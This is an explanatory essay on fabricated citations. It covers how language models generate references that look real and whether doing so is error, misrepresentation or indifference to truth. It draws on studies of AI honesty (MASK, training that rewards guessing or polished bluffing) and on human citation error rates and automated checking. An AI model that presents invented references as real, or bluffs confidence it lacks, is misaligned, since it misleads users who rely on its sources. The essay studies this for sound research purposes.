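# Fabricated citations as a test of whether language models are dishonest or ignorant

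## What counts as a fabricated reference, and when one is a lie

A fabricated reference is a reference to a work that does not exist. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce such references when people ask them for sources. This can cause practical harm. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), by Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, describes how a US judge sanctioned two New York lawyers over a brief with several fictitious court cases that ChatGPT had generated. Fabricated references are also useful for theory because anyone can check whether a work exists, so researchers can count them. They can then use them to study a harder question, which is whether a model that presents something false as real lacked the information to do better, or had grounds for doubt and presented it as real anyway.

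A fabricated reference in the "Make America Healthy Again" report, from a US government commission on health, became widely known in May 2025. It credited the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes with a JAMA Pediatrics article whose title begins "Changes in mental health and substance use among US adolescents" (Fortune, 2025). Keyes works on that subject and the journal is real, but she told NOTUS, the news outlet that broke the story, that the paper was not. The journal confirmed this to ABC News, in *RFK Jr.'s MAHA report contained nonexistent studies*. The reference was not a garbled version of some other article either, because Keyes had published nothing on the topic in that journal "with that co-author group, or with that title", according to the statement in Undark's *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025). It counts as fabricated whether a person or a program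 wrote it.

NOTUS found seven sources in the report that do not appear to exist. It also found citations that misstated the conclusions of real studies. This is a quotation error rather than a fabrication, because the work exists but does not support the claim. A wrong author, year, page or identifier in a reference to a real work is a bibliographic error. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of "Smtih" for "Smith". A reader can still find the paper despite the misspelling, but can't find a fabricated paper because it doesn't exist.

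Researchers define fabricated references differently. Most use the word "hallucination", which usually means plausible but false output, and some also apply it to bibliographic errors. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference checking, treats a reference as a set of fields (title, authors, identifier, venue and year) and counts it as hallucinated if no authoritative source matches all the essential ones. Read literally, that definition includes a real paper cited with the wrong authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the computing education literature, uses a stricter definition. Its reviewers counted a reference only when repeated manual searches found no matching publication and the entry contained verifiably made-up details. They did not count incomplete references to identifiable works.

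The choice of definition affects the totals. Ansari examined 100 hallucinated citations in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) summarizes the results and reports that only 66% were total fabrications. A narrow definition might therefore exclude up to 34 of the 100.

### How a model comes to write one

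A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training, in which the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of text well. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan describes the basic function as generating "statistically likely continuations of word sequences".

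References have a rigid form, which this procedure reproduces easily. Suppose the text so far is a request for studies of adolescent mental health, followed by the surname Keyes. The names of frequent co-authors become likely, then a year, then words common in the field's titles, then a journal that publishes on the subject, then a volume and page numbers in a sensible range. If the training text contained a famous paper's details thousands of times, one continuation is much more likely than the others at each step, and the reference comes out right. If the paper is obscure, or no paper fits the request, the probability is spread over many plausible titles, and the model still picks one. In closed-book use, where the model answers from its training without search or documents, it doesn't check a catalogue at any step.

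In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon. DeepSeek gave a title on algebraic methods, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one on learning and playing games, from MIT in 2007. All three titles are believable for a computer scientist, but none of the titles or years was correct.

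Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that a system which predicts the next word could not have avoided fabricating a reference. Their analysis of error does not depend on next-word prediction, and they point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. The token-by-token procedure explains why a fabricated reference looks like a real one, but it doesn't settle whether the model also held information in its parameters that could have marked the reference as doubtful.

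### Error, lie or indifference

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) distinguishes truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one believes. A model that repeats a fabricated reference because it appeared many times in the training text is untruthful but may be honest. If a model guesses at a title, presents the guess as fact and happens to name a real paper, its statement is true but the model may not be honest.

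There is also evidence that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared what models stated under pressure to mislead with what they answered when asked neutrally. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training computation (rank correlation 87.3%), while honesty fell (−59.9%). Those models are now old, but the result is still a reason not to treat a drop in fabricated references as a gain in honesty, since a model that has memorised more papers will fabricate fewer references whether or not it is more honest.

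Kalai and colleagues describe fabrication as error. They trace it to the statistics of training, and they blame its persistence on benchmarks that give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. They compare models to students in an exam, including students who bluff by handing in plausible answers they have little confidence in. This comparison doesn't quite fit the word "error", because a student who bluffs is doing more than making a mistake.

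A fabricated reference must meet further conditions to count as a lie. Ren and colleagues use a standard philosophical definition, in which a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes with the intention that the hearer accept it as true. Experiments on lying usually supply the intention from outside. Ren and colleagues build it into their scenarios and do not check for it separately. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), the instructions either tell the model to mislead or give it a role with a motive, such as a salesperson who must sell a product at any cost. A request for five papers on sleep gives a chatbot no such motive, unless the pull towards satisfying the request counts as one. For references, it is therefore more useful to ask whether the model misrepresents them, which means presenting a reference as real while holding information that it is not, or that the model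 cannot tell. This question leaves out the intention to deceive and keeps the part of the definition that an experiment can test.

On a further account, both "error" and "lie" assume a concern with truth that the model lacks. This account borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter ignores it and may not mislead anyone about the facts. The Language Log post *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt on the bullshitter: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise". The post takes its title from a 2024 article by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, who applied Frankfurt's idea to chatbots.

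In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) attributes the indifference to a stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. Raters like complete, polished answers and mark down admissions of ignorance, so the chatbot learns to sound as if it knows. DeVilling's examples include perfectly formatted citations with invented authors, journals and identifiers. DeVilling claims that the reward depends on the impression an answer makes and not on whether it is true, and ascribes no intentions to the model.

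This goes too far as a general claim. Raters do notice some falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues list this same kind of training among the methods that have reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions. A narrower version seems right for references, because a rater who does not look a reference up cannot tell a good fabrication from a real paper and will reward both equally.

*Truthful AI* offers a way to discuss such cases without settling what the model believes. It uses "lies", in quotation marks, for "falsehoods that are actively selected for", so whether a falsehood is a "lie" depends on the model's training. In this sense, a fabricated reference could be a "lie" even if the model had no beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) offers the comparison of a stick insect, which is highly adapted to cause false beliefs in observers but is a poor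 example of strategic deception.

These accounts lead to different expectations. If fabrication is plain error, the model should have no information that could distinguish the fabricated reference from a real one. If it is misrepresentation, the model should have that information but present the reference as real anyway. If it is indifference, the model may or may not have the information, and having it should make no difference to what the model writes.

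### Whether a model can believe that a paper exists

Calling a model honest or dishonest assumes that it has something like beliefs. Shanahan (2022) objects that a simple question-answering system built on a language model does not, properly speaking, have any. Such a system has no access to the world its sentences describe, so it cannot check what it said, find that it was wrong, and adjust what it does. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" properly applies to things that can do this.

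One reply, made in *Are language models rational?* (2024), is that a model can name the capital of France, so it knows the capital, and to know something is to believe it. This won't persuade anyone who shares Shanahan's doubts, because they will deny that the model "knows" the capital in the full sense. A more useful point in the same paper is that not every representation is a belief, because a false belief is defective but a daydream isn't defective for being false. A model might represent a title as the kind of thing Keyes would write without representing it as a paper that exists.

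The more practical reply is to define belief by behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's definition, under which a model believes something if, when asked directly, it consistently says so or says things consistent with it. Ren and colleagues turned a similar idea into a procedure. They asked the model a neutral question three times, with no pressure to mislead, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they conflict, or the model shows no knowledge, the model has "no belief" on the point, and its statement cannot count as a lie.

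Whether a belief in this thin sense is worth talking about depends on whether it predicts anything. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this in three settings: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. In each setting they took 500 cases and put 16 differently framed questions to each model about every case. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single number *z* for each case, between 0 and 1, which they read as the model's degree of belief. For yes-or-no decisions they assumed the relation

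logit Pr(yes) = *a* + *b* · logit(*z*),

where logit is the logarithm of the odds, and *a* and *b* are constants for each question. If the model has no coherent belief, no single number should be able to reproduce its answers. For highly capable models one number did well. Inferred from some of the answers, it ranked the held-out ones correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Adding a second number brought no detectable improvement. Weaker models were much less predictable.

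This is good evidence that "belief" is a workable word for what strong models do, though it gives less support to using the word for the models of 2023. The evidence doesn't fully extend to references, because in all three settings the model was given evidence to weigh, whereas a question about an obscure article requires recall. A model may have a stable view on one kind of question but not the other.

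Shanahan has also softened the objection. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan calls loose talk of belief perfectly natural and says that caution becomes less necessary as developers add capabilities to a system. Shanahan's example involves a fabricated reference, with someone telling a colleague that ChatGPT "thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of".

The behavioural definition is hard to apply because the way a model is questioned can change its answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that a context meant to induce a lie may instead change what the model believes, and that models readily role-play. A request for "five existing papers" already implies that five exist. Once the model has written a reference, it may use that text as evidence for its next answer. Testers should therefore ask neutral questions in a fresh session.

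### Four cases

Given a working definition of belief, we can apply the test to any reference that a search has shown to be fabricated. We check whether the model held information bearing on the work's existence and whether it asserted the reference as real.

| | The model asserts the reference | The model does not assert it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model holds information about the work** | Possible misrepresentation | Informed rejection |
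| **The model holds no information about the work** | Guessing | Ignorance admitted |

Abstention means saying "I don't know", or giving fewer references than the user asked for, instead of guessing. Admitted ignorance is one form of it. Informed rejection would occur if a model had learned enough about Keyes's publications to rule out the JAMA Pediatrics article and left it off the list.

The top left cell is marked "possible" because a model can have information without using it. People sometimes call a colleague by the wrong name even though they know the right one. Similarly, a model could consistently answer that a paper does not exist and still have generated the reference without using whatever underlies those answers.

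The hardest distinction in the table to apply is between guessing and misrepresentation. A model with no information about a work may still have information about its own ignorance, as the bluffing student does. Presenting the reference as real would then also be misrepresentation, since the definition covers speakers who have information that they cannot tell whether their claim is true. Conflicting answers to neutral questions do not determine which case applies, because they show that the model has no settled belief but not that it registers this.

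A later confession doesn't show that a model lied. DeVilling reports that a chatbot gave the exact time in Tokyo and, when challenged, apologised for having no access to real-time data. DeVilling concludes that honesty requires prompting. But the user had just told the chatbot that it lacked this access, so the apology may only have repeated what the user said.

An entry in a list of references counts as an assertion, because readers take it to mean that the work exists, unless it comes with a warning such as "I am not certain this article exists." DeVilling shows why an internal measure of confidence cannot replace the warning. A model that answers 50 questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right is perfectly calibrated, but if it states all 50 answers flatly, its users can't tell which to doubt.

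### Why references suit the test

The same table would fit any false statement, but it would be hard to fill in for most of them, because historical judgements are open to dispute and a summary can be half right. Agrawal and colleagues propose references as the "model organism" for research on hallucination, as the fruit fly is for genetics, largely because real and fabricated references are so easy to tell apart. Titles do not change, they are specific enough that they rarely appear on the web by chance, and publishers want people to find them. Agrawal and colleagues labelled references by searching for the exact title. Four computer scientists separately checked 100 of the results, and one agreed with the search every time while the other three agreed on 99%.

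References are also hard to guess correctly. Someone who guesses at true-or-false questions will be right about half the time, and the correct guesses will look like knowledge. Each real title has so many plausible alternatives that a closed-book model which gives a complete and correct reference has almost certainly learned it. An experimenter can also ask about parts of a reference, such as its authors or year, without asking outright whether the work exists. Agrawal and colleagues use this approach to question models about their own output.

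It isn't always clear whether a cited paper exists. A reference with a slightly altered title and two wrong authors may be a mangled real paper or an invention, which is why *Testing Our Foundations* needed a second reviewer for entries that had no credible publication record. A search is also only a rough proxy for what the model could have learned, since a real paper may never have been in its training data, though Agrawal and colleagues found such cases to be quite rare. They worked with computer science, where nearly everything is online. A failed search is weaker evidence of fabrication for a chapter in a 1970s conference volume that no publisher has digitised.

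## How often people cite wrongly, and how their errors spread

A language model's rate of citation errors is hard to judge without knowing how often people make them. Medicine has the best figures, because medical researchers have been checking one another's references since the 1980s. They have mostly studied quotation errors, with less work on bibliographic errors and very little on fabricated references.

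### Quotation errors

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations, meaning passages that cite a source for a claim, whether or not they repeat the source's words. They estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0) and that 8.0% had a major error, which usually means the source did not support the claim at all. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, gives an example in which authors wrote that their human subjects' blood lead levels were too low to suggest kidney trouble, but cited a study of rats whose kidneys were still failing after their lead levels had returned to normal.

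The 16.9% total also includes minor errors, such as "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. It includes secondary quotations too, where an author cites a review article for a result from another study. The 8.0% is therefore the better human figure to compare with a model's rate of unsupported citations.

The confidence interval only describes uncertainty about the average, and individual studies vary far more. Baethge and Jergas's 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new, similar study's result would probably fall, runs from 5% to 46%. Part of this spread seems to come from real differences between journals. Mogull compares two studies of orthopaedic journals from almost the same years, which found error rates of 34.2% and 17.9%. The two journals that appeared in both studies had similar rates in each (15.8% and 16.2% for one, 22.8% and 20.0% for the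 other), so the choice of the remaining journals may explain the gap.

Identifying citation errors also involves judgement. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier review by the same two researchers, found only one study that had measured agreement between raters separately for major and minor errors. That study's raters agreed poorly on minor errors (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

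Error rates for citations to a single paper can be much higher. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* reports that 70% of citations to one paper on folic acid were inaccurate, compared with 12.3% of citations to 19 other papers from the same laboratory. Baethge and Jergas left out studies of this kind, since researchers may choose a paper because they have noticed others misquoting it. Outside medicine, The College Fix's *1 in 4 citations in leading history journals are inaccurate* describes a similar problem.

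Baethge and Jergas found no improvement over time. The estimated trend was nearly flat, although its confidence interval is consistent with the odds of an error falling by about 3% a year. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so the people who made them worked almost entirely without chatbots.

### Why the estimate fell from 25.4% to 16.9%

In 2015, Jergas and Baethge put the total error rate at 25.4%, based on 28 studies. The main change by 2025 was in the denominator used to calculate the rate, and medical authors had not become more careful.

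Most studies sample references from the lists at the end of articles and then check the passages that cite them. Suppose an article cites a trial three times and gets it wrong once. The error rate is 100% if you divide by references and 33% if you divide by quotations. The 2015 analysis mostly divided by references, and where a study's data allowed a choice, it counted more than one error per reference. In 2025 Baethge and Jergas divided by quotations. If a study had not reported how many quotations it covered, they multiplied its number of references by 1.56, the average number of quotations per reference in studies that had. This method gives an error rate of 17.0% for the 28 older studies.

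Mogull had already shown that the error rate depends heavily on whether errors are divided by the number of references or the number of quotations. In 15 studies of original research articles, the same 804 errors amount to 24.1% of 3,337 references but 14.5% of an estimated 5,535 quotations. Mogull left secondary quotations out of both figures.

The lower figures may be too low. Ten of Mogull's 15 studies did not report how many quotations they covered, and several recorded only one result per reference, in one case for the first passage that cited it. In such studies, the number of references already equals the number of quotations checked, so multiplying it by Mogull's factor of 1.66 adds quotations that nobody assessed to the denominator. Other studies recorded only the worst error for each reference, which would miss a second wrong quotation of the same source. Baethge and Jergas, who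 describe their approach as conservative, report results that fit this suspicion, since error rates averaged 12.7% in studies with an estimated denominator and 21.5% in the rest. It seems quite possible that the true rate is closer to one in five than one in six.

### Bibliographic errors

Mistakes in the details of a reference seem to be even more common. Malcolm Wright and J. Scott Armstrong collected error rates ranging from 31% in public health journals to 67% in obstetrics and gynaecology, according to a reader who quotes them in a comment on a Scholarly Kitchen post (2014).

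Counting only wrong volume numbers, page numbers and years gives a much lower figure. Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury, electrical engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, did this for citations to twelve well-known physics papers. The data in their *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* add up to 914 misprints in 17,879 citations, or about 5%. The rate for individual papers ranged from 2% to 15%, and was highest for a paper with a five-digit page number, which gives people more digits to get wrong. The citation database introduced some of these errors. When Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 of the misprints against the citing articles, 16 of the citations were correct there.

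### Works that never existed

Nobody has studied how often people cited nonexistent works before 2023 as extensively as researchers have studied quotation errors in medicine. Mogull quotes an early warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary". When a reference was so faulty that checkers could not find the source, Jergas and Baethge excluded it from their quotation error rates. This was reasonable, since nobody can compare a claim with a source they can't find, but their figures therefore leave out any fabricated references among the untraceable ones. Such references were probably rare. Even in 2023, when ChatGPT was already available, only one in 1,400 articles by researchers in the Netherlands contained one, according to Delta's *number of ghost references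 in scientific articles growing rapidly*.

The best-documented case began with a sample reference in an Elsevier journal's instructions for authors, included only to show the format. It cited "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, published in 2000 in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*. Neither the article nor the journal existed. The statistician Pieter Kroonenberg noticed the reference, and Harzing and Kroonenberg (*The mystery of the phantom reference*, 2017) found that it had been cited by 398 publications in the Web of Science, a large citation database.

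Nearly 90% of these were conference papers, and about two thirds of the conference papers appeared in Procedia, an Elsevier series. Conference organisers gave authors a template that ended with the sample reference. Harzing thinks some authors forgot to delete it or did not realise that they should. Fewer than 0.5% of the roughly 85,000 Procedia papers contained the mistake, but that was enough to make a nonexistent article look influential.

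Some papers cited the article in support of a claim, which a forgotten line at the end of a document does not explain. Harzing checked the 20 most-cited papers that listed it and could open 12, eight of which used the made-up article to support a statement on an unrelated subject. Harzing suspects that numbered references were partly to blame, since the text shows only "[1]" and the author and editor don't see the title beside the claim. A software fault may also have contributed. In a follow-up, *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), Harzing found eight more journal articles that used the reference in this way, and in six of them it was number 1 in the list. The Web of Science total had passed 500 by then, and Rutgers (2020) gives a Google Scholar count of 1,180.

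If Harzing is right, a fabricated reference appeared in support of specific claims even though nobody believed the work existed or meant to cite it.

### How a misprint spreads

The authors who left in the template reference probably got it from a document the organisers sent them. Authors also take references from one another's lists, and Simkin and Roychowdhury found a way to estimate how often this happens.

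*Read before you cite!* examined citations of a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless that had been cited about 4,300 times. Of these citations, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. It is very unlikely that 78 people made the same typing error independently, so most of them must have copied it.

Let *T* = 196 be the total number of misprinted citations and *D* = 45 the number of different misprints. Each different misprint must have had a first author, and the other 151 misprinted citations are copies. If we assume that all 45 first authors took their details from the original paper, a first estimate of the share of misprinted citations that were based on the original is *D*/*T* = 45/196, or 23%.

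Some of those 45 may have been copying too and made a new mistake in the process, so Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model. Each new author comes across the paper in the reference list of an article that already cites it. With probability *R* the author takes the details from the original, and otherwise copies them from the list. In either case, the author introduces a new misprint with probability *M*. After *N* citations there should be about *N* · *M* different misprints. Misprinted citations arise either from new mistakes or from faithful copies of old ones, so once their share of all citations has settled down, it satisfies

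*T*/*N* = *M* + (1 − *R*)(1 − *M*) · *T*/*N*.

Replacing *M* with *D*/*N* and solving for *R* gives

*R* = (*D*/*T*) · (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*).

For the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper this is (45/196) · (4,104/4,255), or about 22%. The estimate falls to 17% after adjusting for the share not yet having settled. In their larger study of twelve papers, Simkin and Roychowdhury ran simulations and reached a combined estimate of 18%, with a 95% probability that the true value was below 34%. They concluded that only about 20% of the people who cite a paper have read it.

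### Objections to the estimate

The other 80% may also have read the paper, since someone can read an article and later copy its page number from another paper's reference list. When *New Scientist* reported that most scientists "do not bother to read the original", the Princeton CITP blog post *Sloppy Science* invited readers to spot the fallacy.

Simkin and Roychowdhury had considered this possibility but thought it rare, because before the internet copying a reference took almost as much effort as typing it from the original. They defined a "reader" generously, as anyone who had at least taken the reference from a trusted source. In the larger study they accept they cannot rigorously prove that copiers had not read the paper, and they appeal to Occam's razor. On their definition, *R* measures where people got the reference, which is a weaker claim than the one in the headlines.

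Chance is unlikely to explain why so many misprints are identical. Simkin and Roychowdhury first put the probability of accidentally repeating someone's misprint at one in 10,000, because they assumed a four-digit page number with one wrong digit could take 10,000 forms, but there are only 36 ways to get exactly one of four digits wrong. Their larger study uses a better estimate of about fifty likely misprints for a typical reference. At those odds, chance would produce about four copies of a given misprint among 196, far fewer than the 78 found.

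Misprinted citations are also not a fair sample of all citations, because people who copy can repeat an old mistake as well as make a new one. Simkin and Roychowdhury accept this in *Theory of citing* (2011), but they argue that misprints can still show how citations spread. In their model, authors copy misprinted and correct references equally often. The 45 original misprints led to 151 copies, an average of about 3.4 each. If each citation taken from the original paper also led to 3.4 copies, then such citations make up one in 4.4 of the total, or 23% again.

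Correcting for the few authors who repeated their own misprints in later papers raises the simple estimate from 23% to 29%. People are also more likely to find a little-cited paper directly than through someone else's reference list. After allowing for this, Simkin and Roychowdhury put the average for papers in *Physical Review D* at about 33%. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2003) reported that a physicist who had studied citation statistics thought 50% was more realistic. Stegmann (2002), writing to a mailing list for specialists in citation data, thought authors might well cite papers they had not read, but that some of the equations probably needed changing.

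The exact share is therefore uncertain, but other evidence suggests that copying is common. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a study of seven papers that quoted a passage from the philosopher Ortega y Gasset and also cited two sociologists who had misquoted it in three places. Six of the seven papers repeated all three mistakes. In another study, 34 of 148 papers repeated a well-known book's error in the title of an article. Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard* mentions an incorrect citation that 21 other papers copied exactly.

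The method would be harder to use today. Many researchers now download references from a database, so one faulty record could produce the same misprint in dozens of articles by people who had all read the paper.

### How an unsupported claim spreads

Authors can also pass on a wrong account of what a paper found, which is more serious than a wrong page number. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) used an automated measure to check how faithfully authors reported earlier findings in 13 million pairs of sentences. When one paper reported a finding inaccurately, later papers that cited both it and the original were even less accurate. The researchers call this the "telephone effect", after the game in which players whisper a message down a line.

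A well-known example is the story that scientists in the 1890s misplaced a decimal point and overstated spinach's iron content tenfold, and that German scientists discovered the mistake in the 1930s. As The Scholarly Kitchen recounts, the anthropologist Ole Bjørn Rekdal and the criminologist Mike Sutton looked for the evidence behind this story. The citations led to no 1930s study correcting one from the 1890s, and the names of the German scientists changed between versions. Many later authors got the story from *Fake!*, Hamblin's 1981 article in the *British Medical Journal*. Rekdal points out, in a passage quoted in *academic urban legends about spinach and iron*, that Hamblin gave no source for the decimal error, and no names or dates that would let anyone check it.

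In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg measured how citation errors spread through a whole field. He studied the claim that β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also damages muscle fibres in the disease inclusion body myositis. He collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

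Ten of the papers contained the main experimental evidence. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and the other six contained data that contradicted or weakened it. Three of those six, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients in total. Researchers found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Yet 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers went to the four that supported the claim.

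Review articles then multiplied the effect. Papers often cited a review instead of an experiment, and other papers then cited those papers. Greenberg counted about 220,000 citation chains supporting the claim, and 63% passed through a single review that contained no original data.

Some authors also changed what their sources had said. One of the six unfavourable papers had found none of the protein or its precursor in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. In another case, researchers had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited them for the statement that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations given for this point about timing, nine led to papers that did not address it.

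Greenberg showed that the published evidence for the claim was much weaker than a reader would have concluded from the citations, but did not test whether the claim was true. Greenberg also found selective or misleading citation in eight of nine funded grant proposals.

### What human errors say about honesty

Careless errors tend to be scattered and close to the truth. About two thirds of the distinct misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury found involved a single wrong, missing or extra digit, or two swapped neighbouring digits. Baethge and Jergas mention time pressure, misreading and revisions in which nobody updates the references as possible causes. An author who has not noticed a slip does not know the reference is wrong, so the error is not misrepresentation.

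People who copy a reference have a fairly good reason to think that the work exists, since somebody else has cited it. If they misrepresent anything, it is whether they consulted the source themselves. Rekdal takes a severe view of this, and a University of Bergen page on Rekdal's work calls it "pretending to have consulted primary sources" and describes it as hard or impossible to expose. Simkin and Roychowdhury could detect copying only through identical misprints, because a correct reference looks the same whether the writer copied it or consulted the paper.

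People who pad their references to raise someone's citation count need to cite real works, because a made-up article brings no one any credit. Techno-Science's *Discovery of scientific fraud aimed at boosting research impact* describes one scheme for inflating such counts. Such padding should produce references that have little to do with the text and repeatedly benefit the same authors or journals. Harzing points out that 500 mistaken citations to a real article could have decided whether its author got a job. Inventing a work makes more sense for someone who only wants a claim to look supported.

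Leaving evidence out is harder to judge. Two of the six unfavourable papers in Greenberg's network came from the same laboratory as the four favourable ones. One of the two reported that immune cells also produced β amyloid, and that this happened in other inflammatory muscle diseases too. The researchers cited other experimental papers on β amyloid 104 times but never cited these results. Greenberg suggests a fairly innocent reason why negative results go uncited, which is that researchers may have nothing further to say about them. The citation record shows what these researchers knew and left out, but not whether they meant to mislead anyone.

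## Checking whether references exist, in one list and across the literature

The only evidence that a paper does not exist is a failure to find it where it should be, so every count of fabricated references depends on how good the search was. A person can check one reference list, but a program has to do most of the searching for millions of references, and some of its mistakes look exactly like fabrications.

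### The steps of a check

The checker first parses each reference, splitting it into authors, title, venue, year and any identifier. The two most useful identifiers are the DOI, a permanent code that a publisher registers for an article, and the PubMed ID, the article's number in the main US index of biomedical papers. Parsing is error-prone because many programs read references from PDF files, where a lost space can merge two fields.

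The program then searches several databases, since none is complete. Crossref holds records for more than 160 million DOIs, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar cover papers from most fields, and Google Scholar also includes theses and reports. The program scores how closely the best record matches the reference and accepts the reference if the score reaches a threshold. A person then checks the rejected references.

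This last step can be slow. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, describe a reference in a 2022 computer security paper to "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly presented at a 2021 conference. When their searches found nothing, they checked the conference's complete proceedings and confirmed that no such paper was there.

Other references are harder to classify because they resemble real papers, and a checker needs a rule for them. Naddaf and Quill report in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, learned from a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited him for a paper he did not recognise. Its title resembled that of a preprint (a paper posted online without peer review) he had put up in 2021.

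### Scoring a match

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave each reference a score out of 100:

score = 60 · *T* + 20 · *A* + 20 · *Y*.

*T* is the number of words that appear in both titles divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring capitals and punctuation. *A* measures how closely the authors' surnames match, and *Y* measures whether the years match. All three range from 0 to 1. A reference that scores 80 or more is "confirmed", and one that scores 65 to 79 is "probable". In the main results, Naser counts every reference below 80 as hallucinated.

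For example, Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cite "AugMix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". The real paper, from 2020, is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". Ten words appear in both titles and 13 appear in at least one, so *T* is 10/13, or 0.77. If the authors and year agree, the score is 46 + 20 + 20 = 86. Naser's rule confirms the reference despite the wrong title, which seems right, since a reader could still find the paper.

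Two harder cases show the limits of the score. Xu and colleagues traced "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" to a real 2019 paper with a much longer title. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, judged "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases" to be fabricated. That citation loosely follows a real 2022 paper and keeps three of the authors' surnames, but the title, the journal and two first names are different. The scores below assume that authors and year count as full matches.

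| Cited title | *T* | Score | Result under Naser's rule | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 0.77 | 86 | Confirmed | Real paper, wrong title |
| Twin-systems | 0.14 | 48 | Hallucinated | Real paper, wrong title |
| Value-Based Biases | 0.22 | 53 | Hallucinated | Fabricated |

The fabricated paper scores slightly higher than one of the real ones, so no threshold would sort all three correctly.

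CiteVerifier, Xu and colleagues' program, compares only titles. It counts how many single-character changes would turn one title into the other, converts the count into a similarity between 0 and 1, and flags anything below 0.9. This allows for a difference of one or two words in a long title. The AugMix titles are about 33 changes apart and the longer one has 77 characters, which gives a similarity of roughly 0.57 on the usual conversion. CiteVerifier would flag AugMix and the other two titles, and a person would then have to check them.

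The weakness of Naser's score is that it accepts a real title with invented authors if the year is right. Such a reference gets exactly 80 and passes, but it gets only 60 if the year is also wrong.

Xu and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.9 because only 0.4% of citations in published papers scored at or below it, compared with 50.3% of citations generated by language models. The choice of threshold can matter a lot. Of the 69,557 references that ten models produced in Naser's study, 42% count as hallucinated at a threshold of 80 and 17% at 65. Naser had another language model look up a sample on the web, and it classified as real 71 of 75 "probable" references and 8 of 75 that had scored below 65. On that evidence, 65 is the better threshold, and the rates Naser reports at 80 count many real papers as hallucinated.

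### False alarms

Fabricated references are rare in published papers, so even a good program for detecting them will mostly flag real references. Xu and colleagues ran the program CiteVerifier on about 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers, published from 2020 to 2025 at eight leading conferences on machine learning and computer security. It flagged 2,530 citations, about one in 870. Sixteen research assistants spent around a month checking these by hand. They found that 1,301 were valid, 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. Of the invalid citations, 136 were bibliographic errors, and nobody could trace the other 603.

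About 71% of the flags were therefore false alarms, although the program had wrongly flagged only about one citation in 1,200.

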